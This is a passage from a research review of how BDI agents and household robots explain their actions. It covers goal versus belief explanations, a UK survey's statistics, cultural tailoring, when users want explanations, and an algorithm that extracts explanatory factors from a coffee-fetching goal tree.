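The experiment doesn't show that citing the user's reasons works better than citing the agent's, because no group heard Sarah's own goals. Every group received explanations, so the advice alone might have produced the same increases.

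### Whose goals to cite

A user who asks an adviser "why?" may mean "why did you recommend this?" or "why should I do it?" An agent answers the first question by citing its own beliefs and goals, and the second by citing the user's. Sarah mostly answered the second. It recommended the same three activities to everyone, so it recommended joining a study group even to a student who thought group study was a waste of time. The student's belief could affect how Sarah argued for the recommendation, but it was not why Sarah made it. In Miller's terms, Sarah's answers are closer to justifying a decision than to explaining it.

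Repeating a user's belief may not be enough to persuade them, either. Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin write in *Changing users' health behaviour intentions through an embodied conversational agent* that encouraging people to change their behaviour requires persuading them to change their goals or their beliefs about that behaviour. The student who dislikes study groups, for example, needs a reason to think differently about them.

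PAL could have answered both questions, because it stored the goals that children had chosen. It could have told a child, "You want to be ready for a sleepover, so I suggested a quiz about what to do when you start shaking." This explanation would be honest only if the child wanted the sleepover and the program had suggested the quiz for that reason. If the goal came from a parent or the hospital, "I want you to learn this" would be more honest, and naming whoever chose the goal would be better still.

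## A household robot: combined explanations and differences between users

Harbers and colleagues recommended explanations that combine a goal and a belief, but had not tested them on users. Kopecka and colleagues did so in a survey about a household robot. For the cleaning robot, such an explanation would be "I thought there was juice on the floor, and I wanted to remove the spill."

### Twenty-eight actions, four kinds of explanation

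The researchers drew a goal tree for the robot, with "To meet the user's need" at the top, and took 28 actions from it. They wrote four explanations of each action: one gave a belief, one a goal, one both, and one only restated the action. For example, when the robot had prepared a meal, the belief explanation was "It was close to a usual mealtime."

Each participant read about all 28 actions in random order, one per page, with a single explanation for each action, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups that saw different explanations of the same action, so no kind of explanation could score higher just because it was paired with easier actions. Each participant saw seven explanations of each kind.

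The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 512 people in the UK through the survey platform Prolific in August 2023. They dropped 9 who failed attention checks and 35 who gave the same answer to a whole series of questions, which left 468.

Adding up a person's seven ratings for one kind of explanation gives a total between 7 and 49. Dividing by seven returns it to the original scale:

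| Kind of explanation | Median total | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restating the action | 20 | 2.9 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between beliefs and goals, as the researchers had predicted. Combined explanations scored highest, or tied for highest, for 64 per cent of participants, so the share who strictly preferred them must be smaller.

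Most of the benefit comes from giving any reason at all. A goal explanation scored 2.3 points more than a restatement, while a combined explanation scored only 0.6 points more than a belief explanation. The restatements told people nothing new but still scored 2.9 out of 7, apparently because some participants gave a few points to any answer.

The survey may have been biased towards explanations that cite the robot's beliefs, because participants couldn't see its surroundings, such as the kitchen clock. They also had to rate an explanation of every action, including actions they might never have asked about. A later study with a kitchen robot looked at when people want an explanation at all.

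### Did people prefer beliefs to goals?

Because some participants gave high marks to everything, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's total for restatements from their other totals. The median adjusted scores were 20 for combined explanations, 16 for beliefs and 14 for goals, and this time the difference between beliefs and goals was significant.

The adjustment can't have revealed this difference, because for each participant it subtracts the same number from the belief total and the goal total. If someone's totals are 40 for beliefs, 37 for goals and 20 for restatements, subtracting the restatement total leaves 20 for beliefs and 17 for goals, so beliefs are still three points ahead.

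The new result probably comes from the statistical test. The researchers used the Friedman test, which replaces each person's scores with ranks and compares the average ranks, and then compared the kinds of explanation in pairs. The first analysis ranked four kinds and the second ranked three, since restatements had become the baseline. Average ranks vary less by chance with three kinds than with four. The correction for multiple comparisons is also milder, because there are three pairs to compare instead of six.

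With 468 people ranking four kinds of explanation, the average ranks of two kinds must differ by about 0.22 to be significantly different under the standard formula. With three kinds, the threshold is about 0.16. If people nearly always ranked restatements last, the gap between beliefs and goals was about the same in both analyses. A gap of 0.19, for example, would be significant with three kinds but not with four.

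*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015), a technical note on comparing algorithms, warns that whether A differs significantly from B can depend on what else is in the ranking. It recommends tests that use only the two things being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Such a test would give the same result for beliefs and goals before and after the subtraction.

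People in this survey may still have liked belief explanations slightly more. The median totals differ by 2, or about 0.3 of a point on the original scale. But the adjusted scores add no evidence for this beyond the raw scores.

### A better mixture, or just more of it?

A combined explanation contains two reasons, while a belief or goal explanation contains one, so it is longer as well as more varied. The survey had no other two-part explanation to compare it with, such as one with two goals ("I wanted to remove the spill, to keep the kitchen floor clean"). If people rated the combined explanation above that one, the mixture of goal and belief would matter, but if they rated the two equally, they may just want more detail.

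There is some reason to suspect the latter. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that people tend to prefer complex explanations to simple ones when they can compare them. Kopecka and colleagues put each explanation on its own page, but after reading 28 of them, participants would have noticed that some were more detailed than others.

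Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a language model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in experiments. The household survey measured only how useful people felt the explanations were, so it can't rule out a similar effect.

However, adding a goal does not always make an explanation more popular. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket without being asked. One explanation gave only the assistant's beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available. Another gave similar beliefs and the assistant's desire to let its owner catch the bus. People did not rank the second significantly higher. The longest of the five explanations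 was not the favourite either.

The desire in that example is obvious from the purchase, which may be why it added so little. A goal and a belief are useful together when neither can be inferred from the other. The goal can then explain what the action was for, and the belief can explain why the robot did it now. Participants in the household survey were asked only "Why did the robot do that?", so each had to supply the foil. A combined explanation is more likely to address whichever foil they had in mind. If the robot could identify the foil, one of the two reasons might be enough.

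### What attitudes to the robot predicted

After rating the explanations, participants answered questions about the robot and how they think. The researchers used regression to estimate how each trait related to the ratings, holding the other traits constant. The next table shows their results converted to the 1-to-7 scale. Each number is the change in the average rating associated with a one-point increase in the trait's score, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

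| Trait | Belief | Goal | Combined | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the robot as rational | +0.12* | +0.12* | +0.09* | +0.03 |
| Sees the robot as autonomous | +0.07* | +0.03 | +0.07* | −0.01 |
| Has a positive attitude to the robot | +0.13* | +0.20* | +0.11* | +0.22* |
| Feels anxious about the robot | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Enjoys effortful thinking | −0.08 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
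| Looks for causes in both the actor and the surroundings | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.09* | −0.12 |
| Attends to the whole scene more than to details | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.16 |

These effects are small. Participants rated the robot's rationality on a single scale from 1 to 7, and someone who gave it the top score would, on average, rate belief explanations only about 0.7 points higher than someone who gave it the bottom score. The table also contains 28 results, and one or two would be significant by chance even if none of the traits mattered. The weaker results, such as those for autonomy, need replication.

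Kopecka and colleagues expected people who saw the robot as rational to prefer explanations that cite beliefs, because citing a belief makes an agent look thoughtful. They expected the same of people who liked the robot. Neither view of the robot was linked to a preference for beliefs. People who saw the robot as rational rated beliefs and goals higher by the same amount. People who liked it rated every explanation higher, including those that explained nothing, and their ratings rose more for goals than for beliefs. High ratings for an explanation may therefore partly reflect goodwill towards the robot.

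The result for autonomy looks more specific, since it was significant only for the two kinds of explanation that contain a belief. The researchers suggest that a robot that cites its beliefs shows it can take in its surroundings and act on them, whereas someone could simply have programmed in its goal. But a significant result for beliefs and a nonsignificant one for goals do not show that their effects differ. The two estimates are only 0.04 apart, and the researchers do not report testing that difference.

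The order of the questions makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Participants judged the robot only after reading 28 explanations of what it had done. Useful explanations may have made the robot seem rational, rather than the other way round.

### Anxious users and restatements

The adjusted scores make more sense for comparing people than for comparing beliefs with goals, but they are easy to misread in both cases. After the adjustment, anxiety about the robot predicted significantly lower scores for all three kinds of reason. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that anxious people may have disliked explanations that told them more about the robot's reasoning because they did not want to engage with it.

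An adjusted score falls if someone rates the reasons lower or the restatements higher, and each adjusted effect is the effect on the reason minus the effect on the restatement. For combined explanations, a one-point rise in anxiety lowered the adjusted score by about 0.20 on the original scale. About 0.06 of this came from lower ratings for the combined explanations and 0.15 from higher ratings for restatements (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Neither part was statistically significant by itself. So more anxious people saw less difference between a reason and a restatement, but there is little sign that they disliked reasons.

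The same applies to people who attend to the whole scene. Their adjusted scores for belief and combined explanations were lower, and the researchers suggest that such people may notice what a belief explanation leaves out. But their raw ratings for those explanations hardly changed, and most of the effect again came from the restatements.

Nothing in these results suggests that designers should give anxious users fewer reasons. A designer who followed the researchers' interpretation and had the robot restate its actions to nervous owners would give them the kind of explanation that participants rated lowest by far.

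### Holistic and analytic thinkers

The last two traits in the table come from a theory of cognitive style. In this theory, analytic thinkers focus on a prominent object, separate it from its background and explain events by its characteristics, while holistic thinkers take in the whole scene and explain events by how an actor and its surroundings interact.

Kopecka, Such and Luck had already connected this theory to explanations in *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024). They asked people about explanations from BDI agents in four scenarios: diabetes care, firefighting, making pancakes and shopping. Holistic thinkers tended to prefer explanations that gave the agent's goals, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer ones that gave its beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religious beliefs, level of education, some fields of study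 and political party. The researchers also looked at social class, but they don't list it among the factors that made a difference. Some combinations of traits seemed to matter too, but the researchers warn that too few people had them for the results to be reliable.

One might expect a different pattern. Beliefs are often about the surroundings, so a person who looks at the whole scene might want to hear them, while a person who focuses on the actor might want to hear its goal. Kopecka and colleagues noticed this conflict and, in the household survey, predicted a link with cognitive style but not its direction.

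The household survey's results only partly match the earlier study's. As in that study, people who attended to the whole scene rated goals higher and beliefs lower, but the two differences add up to only about 0.04 of a point. People who looked for causes in both the actor and the surroundings, which is also a sign of a holistic style, leaned the opposite way by a similarly small amount. Their only significant preference was for combined explanations. This fits the theory well, since a combined explanation covers both the actor's aim and its circumstances, but it doesn't follow from the earlier result.

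Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. When people have to choose between two explanations, a slight preference can look decisive, because someone who finds beliefs a tenth of a point more useful than goals could pick the belief every time. Ratings show how small the preference is. The household survey also asked about gender, religion, education and politics, but the published analysis leaves them out, so it provides no evidence for or against the earlier links with those traits.

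### The case for tailoring to culture

Psychologists have often used the holistic and analytic styles to describe differences between East Asia and the West. If the styles affect which explanations people like, an explanation that works for users in the UK may not work for users in South Korea. Kopecka and colleagues recruited only in the UK to keep such differences out of their results, and they warn against applying the findings elsewhere.

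In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) think the whole field has this kind of problem. They distinguish internalist explanations, which cite what is going on inside an agent, from externalist ones, which cite rules, roles or circumstances. For example, an internalist explanation of why a nurse helps a patient is that the nurse wants to, and an externalist one is that it is a nurse's job. In the psychological studies they cite, people in individualist countries such as the USA mostly gave internalist explanations, while people in more collectivist countries such as India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more externalist ones.

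Explanations that cite goals and explanations that cite beliefs are both internalist. If Peters and Carman are right, the debate about which of the two to give may overlook the externalist explanations that many people would prefer. In one of their examples, an exercise app tells a student that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Their externalist version is that the exercise suited most users at the student's level. For the cleaning robot, an externalist explanation could be, "It's my job to keep this floor clean, and there was juice on it."

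To find out whether researchers had considered culture, Peters and Carman searched for studies published between 2012 and 2022 that had tested AI explanations on people, and analysed 206 of them. Carman and Peters (2024), in *Understanding AI outputs*, summarise the results:

- 93.7 per cent of the studies showed no awareness that culture might affect how people respond.
- 48.1 per cent did not report the participants' cultural background.
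- Of those that did, 81.3 per cent had sampled only Western populations, 8.4 per cent only non-Western ones and 10.3 per cent a mixture.
- Also among those that did, 70.1 per cent extended their conclusions beyond the population they had studied, for example to "users" or "people".

These figures show that researchers have neglected the question, but not that people in different cultures want different explanations from machines. Peters and Carman say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested their pairs of internalist and externalist explanations, and they ask researchers to do so.

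The contrast may also be smaller for robots than it appears. The household survey counts "It was close to a usual mealtime" as a belief explanation because it comes from a belief in the goal tree. But it leaves out "I thought", so it reads as a statement about the circumstances, and someone who prefers externalist explanations might be happy with it. A survey in several countries could test this cheaply by comparing "I thought it was close to a usual mealtime" with the shorter version.

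But rewording can introduce claims that aren't true. Saying that an exercise suited most users at a student's level is a factual claim about those users. If the app never compared the student with anyone else, this externalist explanation is unfaithful, however well it fits local habits. A designer can choose among the true reasons or phrase them differently, but can't add a rule or a role that played no part in the decision.

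### Eleven countries that didn't fit

Tailoring explanations by country assumes that designers know how people in each country think. *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on this. The researchers tested 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. In three visual tasks, the students had to either find a shape within a larger pattern or recognise the pattern as a whole. The researchers used reaction times to estimate how analytic and how holistic each student was.

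The countries did differ, but contrary to the theory, those with a reputation for holistic or analytic thinking did not consistently show it. The Filipino students performed much like the Slovak ones, according to *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), from the University of the Philippines, where one of the researchers works.

The researchers also looked for groups of people who were strong in analytic thinking and weak in holistic thinking, or the reverse, and found none. If the two styles are not opposites, a robot can't sort its users into two types and give each type its own explanation.

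Visual puzzles are very different from explanations, and university students from different countries may resemble one another more than their compatriots do. Other measures do show regional patterns. UC Santa Barbara describes a project on dialectical thinking, or comfort with contradiction and change. People in South Korea, Japan and China showed the highest levels, many English-speaking countries were nearer the middle, and Latin American countries tended to be lower. Dividing the world into the West and everyone else would group Latin America with East Asia, even though they are at opposite ends of this scale.

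Choosing an explanation based on a user's country therefore relies on two uncertain assumptions. The 11-country study found no reliable link between country and cognitive style, and the two studies by Kopecka's team only partly agree on how cognitive style relates to the explanations people prefer. Researchers could avoid both assumptions by showing the same explanations to people in several countries and asking what they think of them.

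### The costs of sorting users

Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to what an individual prefers. Suppose 60 per cent of holistic thinkers preferred explanations that cite goals, and 60 per cent of analytic thinkers preferred explanations that cite beliefs. These figures are invented and probably overstate the difference. Even if a robot identified every owner's thinking style correctly and chose explanations to match, it would still give four in ten owners the kind they liked less.

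When the groups are nationalities or religions, such a mistake is also a stereotype. An owner born in Korea could reasonably take offence on noticing that their robot talks about duties while a neighbour's talks about goals. Peters and Carman warn that categories such as individualist and collectivist can make diverse populations seem uniform. They suggest studying which explanations satisfy which users, and in which applications, without starting from those categories.

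Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* that differences in cognitive style could explain gender differences in how people experienced AI products. If the same is true of explanations, cognitive style would be a better basis for tailoring them than demographic groups. Tailoring by gender would give the wrong explanations to people whose style is unusual for their gender.

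Using the links that Kopecka's team found would also raise privacy problems, because a household robot would have to know or guess its owner's religion and political party. European data protection law gives both kinds of information special protection, and a robot could infer a good deal about them from bookshelves, visitors and mealtimes. Asking about cognitive style is less intrusive, but people would still have to fill in a psychological questionnaire before the robot explained its actions to them.

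The gains don't seem to justify tailoring explanations to users' traits. In the household survey, a one-point difference in any measured trait was associated with a change of at most about 0.2 in a reason's rating. Giving the combined explanation instead of a belief raised the rating by about 0.6 and required no information about the user. The combined explanation also makes the choice between goals and beliefs less important, because it contains both.

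That makes a combined explanation a sensible default, at least for UK users and until someone has tested it against other explanations of the same length. It won't suit everyone, since 36 per cent of participants gave their highest score to another explanation. The robot could adapt to its owner without knowing how they vote, either by letting them ask for less detail or a different reason, or by learning from their choices, as a food-choice assistant in a later study did.

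## A kitchen robot: when people want an explanation

In the household survey, people rated an explanation of every action, but few owners would want to hear a reason each time their robot closes a drawer. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) examines both when people want an explanation and what it should contain.

### The closed dishwasher

In the main example, a user asks a robot to clear used cups from a table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to go there first. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher and opens it. The robot can't open the door while holding anything, but the user may not know this.

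The researchers wrote six kitchen scenarios like this one, each with an action likely to surprise people. They recruited 33 volunteers, including students, doctoral researchers and faculty members, from several academic institutions. Participants saw a still picture of the kitchen and the robot, then read a description of each scenario. Most of the analysis of surprise uses 120 responses, an average of between three and four per person.

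For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, wrote why they thought the robot had acted that way, and said whether they wanted it to explain. They then rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5. The table paraphrases the explanations for the dishwasher scenario and gives the average ratings across all scenarios.

| Kind of explanation | Content in the dishwasher scenario | Average rating |
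|---|---|---|
| Key context | The door is closed, I can't open it with my hands full, and I'm opening it now. | 4.38 |
| Key context and a later step | The same, plus: I'll fetch the cups next. | 4.06 |
| All current beliefs | There are used cups on the table, they belong in the dishwasher, the door is closed, and I can't open it with my hands full. | 3.88 |
| All current intentions | I aim to open the dishwasher, load the cups, close the door and start the machine. | 3.34 |
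| Overall goal | My task is to load the used cups. | 1.59 |
| Action only | I'm opening the dishwasher. | 1.53 |

### Four hypotheses

**Surprise makes people want an explanation.** The results support this. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the researchers entered the ratings as 1 to 5, their model is:

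odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise

The estimated chance of wanting an explanation is 42 per cent for someone who is not at all surprised, 89 per cent for someone in the middle of the scale and 99 per cent for someone who is extremely surprised. A robot that explained only surprising actions would therefore disappoint many people who wanted a reason even though they were not surprised. The 42 per cent figure may be too high for routine chores, because the researchers chose every action because it was odd.

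The confidence interval is probably too narrow because the same people answered several times and the researchers don't report adjusting for this. Someone who always wants explanations would count three or more times.

**Context is the most useful content.** The three explanations that mentioned the closed door and the robot's full hands all scored higher than the three that didn't. The explanation that gave the overall goal scored very badly, although goal explanations did fairly well in the household survey. This is probably because the user had just given the order and already knew the goal. Loading the cups also explains going to the table just as well as going to the dishwasher. The result is a good reason to avoid repeating the user's order, but not to avoid goals in general, since a more specific goal, such as "I want the door open before I pick anything up", might have scored much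 better.

**The explanation should give the key belief.** The key-context explanation scored half a point higher than the full list of beliefs, where the same facts were mixed in with obvious ones. However, the key-context explanation also included what the robot was doing, which may account for part of the difference.

**The explanation should cover only the relevant part of the plan.** Adding that the robot would fetch the cups next lowered the average rating by 0.32. This comparison is cleaner because the two explanations differ only in that step. The researchers call the step redundant, but it might reassure a user who feared that the robot had forgotten the cups.

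Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences between explanations. They conclude that people want to hear the intention behind a confusing action together with the relevant context. But the highest-rated explanation gave the robot's current action, not a goal, and none of the six explanations paired a specific goal with the key belief. That combination did best in the household survey, so this study should have tested it too.

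### Detecting a surprising action

The researchers then designed a method for BDI robots. For each action *a*, the robot keeps a list, N(*a*), of the actions that the user would expect next. It uses the lists as follows:

1. The programmer can fill the lists in advance with actions that often go together, such as opening a door and going through it. If the lists start empty, the robot explains every new sequence once.
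2. When the robot adopts a plan, it goes through the actions in order and checks whether each is on the list for the action before it. If not, the robot marks it for explanation.
3. The robot adds the marked action to the list, so it won't explain the same sequence again.

The robot can keep separate lists for different people. Someone who told it to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, but a housemate may not.

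A list of action pairs takes little storage and is easy to inspect, but it only roughly models what a person expects. Once the robot has explained a sequence, it treats that sequence as familiar, even if it has a different reason next time. It also checks only the actions it plans, so it would not notice if it surprised someone by dropping a cup.

Another gap in the published procedure is that it compares actions only within a single plan. The first action of a new plan therefore has no earlier action to be compared with, even though a change of plan is likely to surprise people. Going to the dishwasher could easily be the first action of a new plan. A programmer could fix this by comparing the first action of each new plan with the last action of the previous one.

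### Composing the explanation

Once the robot has marked an action, it builds the explanation from its plans:

1. It collects the conditions that led it to adopt the current plan and the plans above it. In the example, one condition is that the dishwasher is closed.
2. It looks ahead, starting with the marked action, for the first action that will change one of these conditions. Here, that action is opening the door.
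3. It reports the conditions and the actions up to that point. The user would hear something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it."

Stopping there leaves out the trip to fetch the cups, which is consistent with the fourth hypothesis. If no action will change any of the conditions, the robot reports the rest of the plan.

The resulting explanation doesn't mention that the robot needs free hands, so it doesn't answer "why not get the cups first?" The method collects the conditions for adopting a plan but not the preconditions of individual actions, which the researchers' model keeps separate. Unless the programmer also makes free hands a condition of the plan, the robot will leave out half of the context that participants found so useful.

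The method could also include too much, because it reports every condition it collects from the higher plans, not just the one the robot is about to change. With a large goal tree, the explanation could resemble the full list of beliefs, which participants rated lower.

Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, and ran it in a simulated household, showing that the method can run alongside the robot's ordinary reasoning. But they did not test the prototype's explanations on users. The participants had rated explanations written for the survey instead. The researchers also did not check whether the method marks the actions that people find surprising. They could start by running it on the six scenarios and comparing its results with the existing surprise ratings.

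### Surprises, failures and routine success

Other studies suggest that people want reasons mainly when something goes wrong or looks odd. For *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of robots in seven types of situation, including errors, inability and success. Participants rated possible responses by the robot, such as apologising, asking for help or explaining why. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot had acted normally and succeeded.

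Whether people dislike the action matters too. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes an online study in which 97 people watched a robot do six surprising things and heard its explanations. The explanations made nearly all the actions easier to understand. They also made three of the four undesirable actions seem more desirable, with no significant change for the desirable ones. Designers should be careful with this second effect, since it can lead people to accept an action they ought to stop.

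When a robot is doing well, people often want to know things other than its reasons. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched or read about robots doing chores. Only about 10 per cent were why-questions, and people rated these 3.58 out of 5 for importance, the second-lowest score of the 12 categories. Questions about how the robot would handle possible problems scored highest, at 4.01. Novices were more likely than experienced people to ask about simple facts, such as what the robot had done. Many of the videos showed robots succeeding at chores, which may be why people asked so few why-questions.

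### Asking, hesitating and looking confused

A robot that can't predict when a user will be surprised could wait for the user to show it. The clearest sign is a question, but people don't always ask. In *Self-Explaining Social Robots* (2022), Stange, Hassan and colleagues left each of 11 people alone with a talking robot for about seven minutes. They told participants to find out what the robot was doing and why, and said they could ask it. Stange and Kopp write that participants were still hesitant to ask.

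Those who did ask made 29 requests and got seven useful answers. The robot failed to recognise 13 of the requests. Another nine came when it had no current action or goal to explain, so it replied, in effect, that it was doing nothing. Many people wanted to know why the robot had just driven away from them, but it couldn't explain this automatic reaction because it kept no usable record of it. The researchers later gave the robot a memory of past actions.

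Users' faces are a much less reliable guide than their questions. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes and made deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting. After each exchange, the user pressed a button to show whether the robot had said something wrong. Software that analysed the users' faces predicted their answers no better than chance, although it could recognise confusion in clips where people showed it plainly.

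Seventeen human raters also did badly. They watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and judged 56 per cent correctly, but would have got 70 per cent by answering "no mistake" every time. Users often noticed a problem without showing it, though having a button to press may have given them less reason to frown or complain.

In some tasks, gaze may help a robot tell when a person wants an explanation. *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) reports that people who need help tend to look at the robot, or glance back and forth between it and the task. But *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a study of AI assistants that track users' eyes, warns that the same gaze pattern can reflect confusion, checking, familiarity or tiredness. It recommends guessing from gaze and then confirming the guess with the user.

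Stronger reactions are easier to interpret but may come too late. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, people leaned in, looked at relevant objects and volunteered information. After repeated errors, some called the robot names and walked away.

### Speaking up or waiting for a question

To predict whether an action will surprise someone, a robot has to know what they expect. In the dishwasher example, what the user expects depends on whether they know that the door is closed and that the robot needs free hands to open it. Running the robot's goal tree twice, once with its own beliefs and once with the user's, would be more thorough than storing pairs of actions. If the two runs lead to different actions, the user will probably be surprised, and the robot should explain the belief that caused the difference.

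Stange and Kopp describe a related system that models the user's understanding of the robot. The robot can choose the path the user expects, or take a different one and explain why. The difficulty is finding out what the user believes. If the robot guesses wrongly, it will either explain something obvious or stay silent when the user needs an explanation.

A robot that explains only on request avoids much of this guesswork, because the user decides when to interrupt and may also reveal the foil in the question. In the collection of household questions, 28 per cent of why-questions named an alternative, such as asking the user before throwing away the milk. But people can't ask about an action they didn't notice, and some won't ask even when they are puzzled.

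Waiting is also a poor policy when the user could prevent a failure. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues showed 186 people videos of a robot packing gearbox parts. In some, the robot warned of a problem before it failed, and in others it explained the failure afterwards. People rated the warnings as more understandable and better timed, and the robot that gave them as more intelligent and trustworthy. These ratings may not be due to timing alone, because the warnings gave the underlying problem, whereas the later explanations gave only the failed step, such as detecting a screw. Even so, an early warning lets someone move the screws within reach before the robot tries to pick one up.

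The kitchen survey doesn't show which policy is better, because someone who says they would like an explanation may want the robot to volunteer it or may be happy to ask. A reasonable design would have the robot volunteer an explanation when it predicts that it will fail or is about to do something the user might want to stop. For other actions, it would remember what it had recently done and answer questions. If the user seemed puzzled, the robot could ask, "Do you want to know why I'm opening the dishwasher first?", and a user who didn't could just say no.

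## A coffee-fetching agent: computing reasons from a plan

The kitchen robot could explain that the dishwasher was closed, but not that it needed free hands to open the dishwasher, because its method did not include the preconditions of individual actions. It also could not explain why it had picked one workable plan over another. Winikoff and colleagues designed an algorithm that can explain both. Harbers and colleagues had taken reasons from fixed places in the goal tree, such as the goal directly above the action. The newer algorithm follows the whole path from the top of the tree to the action and, at each choice, also checks the options the agent did not take.

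### Three ways to get coffee

The running example concerns Jo, an academic visiting another university, who can get coffee in three places:

| Place | Quality | Cost | What Jo needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen near Ann's office | Poor | Free | A staff card to work the machine |
| Ann's office | Good | Free | Ann to be there |
| A shop a few buildings away | Very good | High | Money |

Jo cares most about quality, then about saving money, then about distance. The algorithm treats Jo exactly as it would treat a robot sent to fetch the coffee, so "the agent" below can mean either. The goal tree looks like this, with the type of each goal in brackets:

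- Get coffee (one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (seq)
    - Get a staff card (one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the kitchen machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (seq)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a coffee pod
    - Get coffee from Ann's machine
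  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (seq)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee from the shop

### The tree in formal terms

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a definition that amounts to this, where the vertical bar means "or":

```
Tree  = (action name, precondition, postcondition)
      | (goal name, type, one or more children)
Child = (condition, Tree)
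Type  = all | seq | one | sone | xone
```

A child of a goal is itself a tree, so goals can contain other goals to any depth. An action's precondition must hold before the agent can carry out the action, and its postcondition holds afterwards. For example, the postcondition of going to the kitchen is being in the kitchen. The preconditions of getting coffee there are being in the kitchen and holding a card. The condition attached to a child instead determines whether the agent may choose that branch.

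The types *all*, *seq* and *one* mean the same as in Harbers and colleagues' trees. The other two are special kinds of choice. With *sone*, the agent considers the options in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds. With *xone*, the conditions exclude one another, so only one option is available at a time.

As the agent acts, it leaves a trace, which is a list of its actions in order. To answer "why did you do X?", the program needs the tree, the trace and a record of which conditions held. It returns a set of explanatory factors, each of which takes one of three forms:

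- D: N (a desire). The agent wanted to achieve N.
- B: C (a belief). The agent believed that C was true.
- V: M < N (a valuing). The agent preferred N to M.

If X is not in the trace, the answer is simply "I didn't."

### The extraction rules

For desires, the program collects every goal above the action, then drops those that only offer a choice, because the option the agent chose implies them and is more specific. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" implies "I wanted coffee". Harbers and colleagues gave similar advice for "one" actions.

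Beliefs come from three places:

1. *Preconditions.* The program cites the preconditions of the action and of every action before it, since the agent could not otherwise have got that far. It leaves out any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. An agent explaining how it got coffee from the shop would therefore cite having money, but not being at the shop, because walking there had taken care of that.
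2. *Conditions on the path.* The program cites the condition of the action and of each goal above it. If the agent went to the shop, one reason is that it had money, which made the shop an option.
3. *Unavailable options.* At each *one* choice on the path, the program finds the options whose conditions did not hold and cites that fact. An agent that went to the shop might say that Ann was not in her office.

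If an option was available at a *one* choice and the agent did not take it, the program reports as a valuing that the agent preferred the option it did take. The explanation therefore includes every rejected alternative, as a belief if it was impossible and as a valuing if it was possible but worse.

The program gives fewer reasons for the special kinds of choice. For *sone*, it cites only the failed conditions of options earlier in the order, since the agent never reached the later ones. For *xone*, it cites no failed conditions, because the condition of the chosen option already rules out the rest. Neither kind produces valuings, as the agent had only one option to take.

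### "Why did you get your own staff card?"

Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. When someone asks why it got its own card, Winikoff's rules return six factors:

| Factor | In words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| D: getKitchenCoffee | I wanted kitchen coffee. | The only goal above the action that is not a choice |
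| B: ownCard | I had my own card. | The action's precondition, which is also its condition |
| B: staffCardAvailable | A staff card was available. | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| B: not AnnInOffice | Ann was not in her office. | An unavailable option |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | I preferred my own card to a colleague's. | A rejected option for getting a card |
| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | A rejected option for getting coffee |

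This translates into English as "I got my own staff card because I wanted coffee from the kitchen, I had a card of my own, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, I preferred my own card to a colleague's, and I preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop."

Jo's usual priorities would have led to the shop, so this agent must care more about money or distance than about quality.

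Few people would want to hear the whole sentence. If the agent has its own card, a staff card is available, so the explanation doesn't need to mention both. Two of the other factors, Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, explain why the agent wanted kitchen coffee, which the listener may not have asked about. The algorithm lists factors that could go into an explanation and leaves most of the selecting to a later step. If the listener names a foil, as in "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", an extension that Winikoff later tested on people cuts the list to two factors.

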